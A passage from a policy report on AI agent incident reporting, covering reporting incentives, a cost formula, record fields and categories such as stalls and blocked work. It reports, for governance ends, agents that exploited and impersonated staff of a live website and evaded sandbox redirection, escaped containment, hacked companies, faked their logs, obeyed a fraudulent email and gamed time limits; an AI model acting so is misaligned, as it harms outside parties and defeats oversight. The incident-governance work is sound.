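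*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a Cornell University memo by Matias and Zhang (2026), argues that this independent reporting is necessary. New York's law identifies risky models by the money and computing power used to train them, but the memo argues that the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Developers also can't observe what happens to models that anyone can download and run. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might find out later than most other people.

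Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone involved in deploying an agent, not only from the developer. They warn that New York's law gives some of these people reasons not to report, and they propose easier ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also say that no standards for AI incidents exist yet, and without them, reports from so many sources would be hard to combine.

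### Two accounts of the same event

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that were not there. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into the site's database, and impersonated Epoch staff by name. Trajectory twice redirected them to a local copy of the site, but both times they recognised it as a copy and returned to the real one.

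Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. The attempts were near misses. No law required either organisation to publish anything, but both published accounts on the same day in November.

Epoch and Trajectory each had information the other lacked. Epoch could see which requests reached its site, while Trajectory knew what it had told the agents and why nobody had stopped them. Trajectory's account mentions a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, which Epoch could not have found in its server logs. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report on it fully afterwards.

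Neely thinks Trajectory was candid because it knew that Epoch would publish, and compares such reports to the private ship inspections and electrical testing that came before government regulation. Neely may well be right, but the case is unusual because Epoch studies AI and had the skill to recognise what was happening, while most people who find a strange entry in a web form will delete it.

### What makes a company report

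The role of outsiders can be put into a simple formula. Suppose reporting an event costs a company an amount r in legal fees, staff time and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a chance p that somebody else reveals the event. The company then bears the same cost r, plus a penalty k for having hidden it, which includes any fine and the damage to its reputation. Reporting is cheaper if

r < p × (r + k), which means k > r × (1 − p)/p

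With a reporting cost of $2 million, the penalty needed to make silence more expensive is:

| Chance that somebody else reveals it | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $18 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 90% | about $220,000 |

If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of being caught not reporting an incident, California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small on its own to make it report. The EU's fines, which Latham & Watkins gives as up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, could be enough for a large developer. If the chance of being caught is 90 per cent, California's fine is more than enough. A state that wants more reports can therefore raise its fines, but it may do better to pay for people to look for incidents.

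Companies don't literally make this calculation, and some report because they think they should. But the formula shows why penalties do little to get minor internal events reported. Only the clerk, her colleagues and one supplier knew about the Friday payments, so there was almost no chance of exposure, and no realistic fine would make the company report them. A regulator would have to make reporting less burdensome instead.

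Legal exposure is probably the biggest drawback of reporting a serious near miss. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts in it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

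A company could confess just to gain immunity. Aviation limits that danger by denying immunity for accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI scheme could similarly protect reports of near misses while still letting people sue if an agent harms them. Such a rule would cover the Friday payments but not the breach of Hugging Face.

NHTSA refused near-miss reports because of the burden. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing it with periodic reports, which could combine many events and leave out identifying details. For urgent events, a company could send a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem.

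Officials could receive **a flood of trivial reports**. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If 30,000 episodes each became a separate report, officials could read them all in about 2,500 hours at five minutes each, little more than a year's work for one person. Writing them would take 60,000 hours at NHTSA's estimate of two hours each, or about 30 people for a year, and investigating them would take far longer.

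Many reported events would be related. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, identified 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in its July tests, but most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Grouping events by cause before reporting them would considerably reduce the number of reports. It could also let companies hide many failures in one entry, so each entry should state how many events it covers.

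**Companies that report more look worse.** In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Judged by disclosed escapes alone, Google would have looked safer than both. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, which Google disclosed nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Arnold and Llerena conclude that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after both had disclosed incidents, probably added to their competitors' concerns about reporting.

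Voluntary sharing among developers avoids this problem but covers very little. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement between leading developers to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it does not cover an agent that stalls or blocks a colleague's work.

Requiring every company to report removes the disadvantage of being honest, but only for events that companies can't easily overlook or redefine. For stalls and ignored instructions, that favours requiring companies to report the total number of events and the number of tasks, rather than a description of each event. A company could still undercount, but it would have to falsify a figure that an auditor can check against its logs, which is riskier than saying nothing.

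The value of descriptions, however, depends on candour. On a form required by law, the clerk will probably record that a supplier's details were wrong and that she corrected them. If she trusts the people who will read it, she may add that she only noticed because the agent had got stuck, and that nobody had been watching the channel overnight. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining different kinds of reporting. The main difficulty with a voluntary scheme for minor events is that nobody yet runs one that an accounts clerk would know about.

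## What a usable event record contains

If an accounts clerk does get a reporting scheme, its form will have to be quick to fill in but detailed enough for someone else to find the cause of an event months later. No standard form exists. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which collects the views of 23 experts, finds no reporting standard even for security incidents involving agents. NIST, the US standards agency, still listed collecting evidence and sharing incident information as future work in November, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

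### Causes and the evidence for them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. The payment case has causes in all of them:

| Group | What it covers | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| **System factors** | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools | The scaffolding let the agent repeat one check without limit |
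| **Contextual factors** | The task, the tools, and the information the agent receives | A fraudulent email, and access to bank details that the agent didn't need |
| **Cognitive errors** | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent followed the email instead of the manager's rule |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person. One event often has causes in several groups, which is useful because different people can fix different causes. For example, the company can take away the agent's access to bank details without waiting for the developer to train a better model.

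Investigators need three kinds of information to find the causes of an event. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding, including prompts, web pages, written reasoning and actions. System documentation gives the exact model version, its settings and recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

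Public accounts rarely include any of this. When researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, the published advisories described the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them why Copilot had complied. They would have needed the email itself, the intermediate prompts, and the history of Copilot's defences. Even the full logs might not establish the cause, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its actions. A record should therefore label the cause as someone's judgement and list it separately from the facts.

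Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post, reduces the record to what the model saw, why it picked a particular tool, and whose authority it acted under. The question of authority is easy to forget, but it was the main one at Amazon because Kiro had inherited an engineer's access.

### How long the logs last and who can read them

Much of this evidence soon disappears. In May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default retention period in September 2026 was 30 days for companies that connect their own software to its models.

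The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for many of these systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. An agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

If a supplier asks on day 45 why a payment never arrived, the developer's copy may already be gone. The company therefore needs its own log. The scaffolding can produce one because everything the agent reads and does passes through it. An Nvidia executive compared this kind of log to an aircraft's flight recorder, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The company should store the log where the agent can't alter it, since agents in the Hugging Face breach faked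 parts of theirs. It should also check that the log is usable, because logs can be useless if they arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable times, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, keeping them longer for risky work such as making purchases, and extending the period if an investigation becomes necessary. The simplest way to extend the period is to have every event report automatically stop the deletion of the logs it refers to.

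Developers and the companies that use agents have these logs, while researchers and the public see only what those companies release. Regulators may be able to demand more data, but Ezell and colleagues doubt that regulators always have the expertise to analyse it, and there was no secure system for sharing it.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an industry group's draft scheme for confidentially sharing AI security incidents and near misses. Members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence, according to Axios. They would have to report events such as unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and breaches of confidential information, but not an agent locking a spreadsheet all morning.

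### A proposed record

Most parts of a good record already exist in different systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance that defines control incidents, tells organisations to score the severity of both incidents and near misses, but leaves a common severity score to future work. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a framework for insurers, has separate columns for available evidence and evidence still needed. This is better than one column, where an empty box could mean either that nobody looked or that no evidence existed.

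The table combines these parts. "New" marks anything that has no direct model in the systems named.

| Field | What to enter | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | A permanent number, and how many agents and runs the event covers | Number from Kumar and colleagues; count of runs new |
| **Categories** | Yes, no or unknown for stall, blocked work, ignored instruction and slow escalation | Multiple labels from Wang and colleagues; these four new |
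| **Severity** | Actual and potential harm, each from 0 to 4 | Separate scoring suggested by NIST, NSA and CISA's guidance; scale new |
| **How someone caught it** | Planned check, luck, or not before it did harm | Blood transfusion services |
| **Times** | Start, detection, alert, acknowledgement, control and notification | Hospitals and California use some; full set new |
| **Reversibility** | Undone, partly undone, permanent or unknown, with the date of the last check | Gap identified by Wang and colleagues; date new |
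| **People affected** | How many, in what role, and whether they chose to use the agent | Affected parties from the AI Incident Database; the rest new |
| **Agent** | Model version, tools and permissions | Ezell and colleagues |
| **Causes and evidence** | Likely causes, evidence kept and evidence missing | Ezell and colleagues; *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* |
| **Exposure** | Number of tasks, in a separate monthly table | Mining and road-safety research |

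A clerk should only have to write a few sentences about what happened. Software can fill in the times, the model version and the permissions, and a safety officer can add the severity and causes later.

### What goes wrong without each field

If an expired password stops fifty agents at once, a database could count one event or fifty. The best rule is to count failures as one event if they happen in the same agent run, or if one cause produces them in several runs before the agents work normally again. Under this rule, the fifty stalls are one event covering fifty runs. The visa applications from May and August are at least two events if the model worked normally in between.

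Suppose one fault stalls 50 agent runs in a month, and ten other runs stall for ten different reasons. That makes 60 failed runs but only 11 faults, and reporting either number alone would be misleading. Engineers need the number of faults to decide what to fix, and anyone calculating a failure rate needs the number of failed runs.

A record also needs to allow several categories for the same event. Suppose 30 events in a month involved blocked work, and 20 of these were also stalls. If the form allows only one category and staff prefer "stall", only 10 events will appear under blocked work. If a new safety officer then prefers "blocked work", the stall count will fall by 20 even though the agent hasn't changed.

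Severity needs two scores on the same scale:

- **0:** no effect on anyone
- **1:** inconvenience or lost time
- **2:** harm or loss that someone can put right
- **3:** serious harm or loss
- **4:** death, or the collapse of an organisation

To score potential severity, a coder changes one fact that could easily have been different and keeps everything else the same, including the agent's real access. In the payment case, the invoice could have matched its order, and the company would have lost £80,000. The coder shouldn't also imagine that the thief had emailed on behalf of every supplier. The case therefore has an actual severity of 1 and a potential severity of 3. The record needs both scores because the actual score alone would rank the Friday payments below the $31 egg purchase, while the potential score alone would make them look the same as a successful theft.

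Coders will still disagree, so the record should flag disputed scores. Kumar and colleagues similarly flagged records where it was debatable whether an agent had acted. Among cases where an agent acted, the share with realised harm ranged from 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how they classified the flagged records. Without the flags, readers would have seen only a single figure, 33 per cent.

If the record doesn't show how someone caught each near miss, a worsening trend can look like an improvement. Near misses might fall from 42 in June to 32 in July while the number caught only by luck rises from 2 to 12.

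A date alone can't show how long a stall lasted, and even exact times are of little use if the systems' clocks are set differently. A British company's agent may log a failure at 9 a.m. local time in July, while the chat system records the resulting alert at 8.30 a.m. Universal Time, which is 9.30 a.m. in Britain. Someone who ignores the time zones will conclude that the alert came half an hour before the failure.

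An event record needs a reversibility field. Without one, 20 deleted files that staff restored in five minutes count the same as 20 that had no backup. The entry also needs the date when someone last checked whether the loss was reversible, because people may recover data that first seemed lost, as PocketOS did.

The record has to include people outside the company, because otherwise the company can make its agent look better by shifting problems onto them. For example, if the agent stops asking clerks about unclear invoices and emails the suppliers instead, clerks might save 400 minutes a month while suppliers lose 2,000. The company also has to give outsiders a way to report problems, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

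Exposure, meaning the number of tasks run, belongs in a separate table, since a record of failures can't contain the runs in which nothing went wrong. The table must be broken down the same way as the records, for example by task type and model version. Suppose a new version causes 80 of a month's 100 stalls but handles 9,000 of the 10,000 tasks. It stalled in about 0.9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 2 per cent for the old version, but would look worse from the stall counts alone.

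### Assigning the four categories

The definitions of the four categories can be turned into a short procedure. A coder answers every question, even after a yes:

1. Did the agent act against a valid instruction that had reached it and was still in force? If so, record an **ignored instruction**.
2. Did it go without progress for longer than the limit for that kind of task, without finishing, handing over or withdrawing? If so, record a **stall**.
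3. Did a person or another system need something and fail to get it because of the agent? If so, record **blocked work**.
4. Did a problem wait longer than the company's limit between the time when someone should have raised it and the time when a responsible person acted? If so, record **slow escalation**.

The rest of the classification depends on the severity scores. An event with an actual score of 2 or more is an incident, and one with an actual score of 1 is a nuisance event. An event with an actual score of 0 or 1 and a potential score of at least 2 is a near miss, so a nuisance event can also be a near miss.

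A few rules help with borderline cases:

- **A locked file that nobody wanted** is not blocked work, though it may be part of a stall.
- **A correct stop followed by an unread alert** is slow escalation, not a stall.
- **If nobody knows whether a rule reached the agent,** the answer to the first question is "unknown", not "no".
- **An attacker's involvement** does not change the category, but the coder notes it in a separate field.
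- **An agent's apparent intentions** don't matter. The SAFE draft likewise states that intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable".
- **If two coders disagree about potential severity,** keep both scores and use the higher one to decide whether to investigate.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still treats the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unsettled. The procedure sets this boundary only by convention, so two companies that use the same convention can compare their counts, but someone who defines "serious harm" differently will get different numbers.

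### A locked file and an unread alert

In another invented case, an agent opens a shared file at 9 a.m. to enter supplier invoices. It tries to log in to a supplier's website, but the password has expired. It keeps trying and keeps the file open. At 10 a.m. it sends an alert, which a clerk reads at 1 p.m. She stops the agent at once, and the file closes.

Under the company's handbook, staff should hear about any problem after 30 minutes without progress, but nobody gave the agent that rule. The company counts a delay as a stall after 30 minutes and as slow escalation after an hour.

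| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Event** | One event, one agent, one run |
| **Stall** | Yes, four hours from the agent's last progress |
| **Blocked work** | Yes: three colleagues needed the file from 9.30 a.m., 11 a.m. and noon, so they lost up to 210 + 120 + 60 = 390 person-minutes |
| **Ignored instruction** | No, because the 30-minute rule never reached the agent |
| **Slow escalation** | Yes, three and a half hours from 9.30 a.m., when someone should have heard about the problem |
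| **Times** | Start and detection 9 a.m.; alert 10 a.m.; acknowledgement and control 1 p.m.; no outsider to notify |
| **Severity** | Actual 1, potential 1: the invoices were not due until the following week |
| **How someone caught it** | Does not apply, since no serious harm was likely |
| **Reversibility** | Undone: the file was intact and the clerk renewed the password |
| **People affected** | Three colleagues, none of whom had chosen to use the agent |
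| **Agent** | Model version from the log; access to the supplier's website and the shared file |
| **Likely causes** | Contextual: expired password. System: no limit on login attempts or file locks. Cognitive: no response to repeated errors |
| **Evidence** | Agent, file and chat logs kept; nothing known to be missing |
| **Exposure** | 400 invoice runs that month, in the monthly table |

This is a nuisance event but not a near miss. It would have been a near miss if the shared file had also contained the payroll, which the company had to send to its bank by 2 p.m. The clerk might still have sent it with an hour to spare, but only because she happened to read the alert in time. If she had checked her messages after lunch, 300 employees would have gone into the weekend without their wages.

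The event is now also a near miss, and luck prevented the harm. One coder might rate its potential severity 2 because the company could have paid everyone on Monday, and another might rate it 3 because some employees would have missed their rent. The company should therefore investigate. But the four categories, the recorded times and the 390 person-minutes are all unchanged, so the two versions would look identical in a database that held only those fields. For blocked work, the form should record whether anything was due and when.

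### Counts, samples and investigations

Software can count frequent events such as stalls, locked files and unanswered alerts. People can then write full narratives for a random sample of these, rather than for every one, and investigate any event with a potential severity of 3 or more, even if it did no harm.

Suppose a company's agents do 20,000 runs a month, which produce 400 events, four of which look dangerous. Staff investigate those four for two working days each, which takes 64 hours. They also spend half an hour each on 20 random events from the other 396 and on 20 random runs in which the software found nothing wrong, bringing the total to 84 hours. Spending half an hour writing a narrative for each of the 400 events would take 200 hours and leave no time to investigate anything properly.

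Deciding which four events look dangerous is the weak point. Software can flag deletions, payments, changes to permissions or bank details, messages to outsiders, and blocked work with a deadline. Employees should also be able to flag an event without giving a reason, just as hospital staff in Bern can call for help because of "concern".

The company can use the random events to estimate how much this screening misses, but the estimate takes many months to become precise. If none of the 20 is dangerous, up to 14 per cent of the other events, or about 55, still could be. After a year of similar months, with 240 narratives and no dangerous event, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. This works only if the company chooses the events at random, because staff will naturally prefer to write about the strange ones, and their sample would reveal little about the rest.

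Investigators should not come from the team that set up the agent. GovAI points out that EU rules did not require an independent outside investigation even after OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. For serious events, investigators may need to rerun the task with the same model version and settings. A company that uses another firm's model will need that firm's help to do this.

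SAFE's draft timetable would suit these investigations but would be far too demanding for a nuisance event such as a locked spreadsheet. It sets deadlines of four business days for a confidential report, 30 days for preliminary public facts where appropriate, and 90 days for an update on repairs.

A public database could accept all of this without overwhelming its editors. Each company would send one table of monthly totals, a few narratives, and the findings of its investigations. The editors would then read perhaps 25 items from this company instead of 400.

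### Privacy

A complete log of an accounts agent contains customers' emails, bank details and perhaps employees' salaries. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in reports and keeping fuller ones for investigators. The event record can leave out names, since "three colleagues in accounts" is enough to count the people affected.

Removing names does not always hide who was involved. If the company has only one accounts clerk, everyone there knows who took three hours to read the alert. A public version should therefore give durations instead of clock times and describe the channel instead of the person. The company can keep the record for years to study trends but delete the raw logs much sooner, unless investigators still need them.

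The clerk also needs protection inside the company. If her manager uses the three-hour delay against her, she will start marking alerts as read before reading them, and the figures will improve even as the service gets worse. The company should not use the record for discipline except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing.

SAFE's organisers say they want learning, not blame, but Axios reports that the draft gives no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* contrasts this with aviation's system, which has collected over a million reports under promises of anonymity and immunity. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" against the draft. That is encouraging, but companies may become more cautious once their lawyers see what an actual report would contain.

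### Gaming the categories

Any of these categories can be gamed once a company's reputation or a manager's bonus depends on it. An agent that restarts itself every 29 minutes will never exceed a 30-minute limit, so a four-hour stall appears in the record as nine short runs. Measuring progress on the task instead of the length of each run prevents this.

Potential severity is the easiest field to manipulate, because a company can avoid an investigation by changing a 3 to a 2. Someone outside the team should rescore a sample of records without seeing the original scores. The company should also publish the share of answers marked "unknown", since a sudden rise may mean that staff are using it to avoid scoring difficult cases.

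Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a definition, such as when a new kind of task needs a longer time limit. They should then count events under both definitions for a few months. If stalls fall from 30 to 12 under the new limit but stay at 30 under the old one, the agent hasn't improved.
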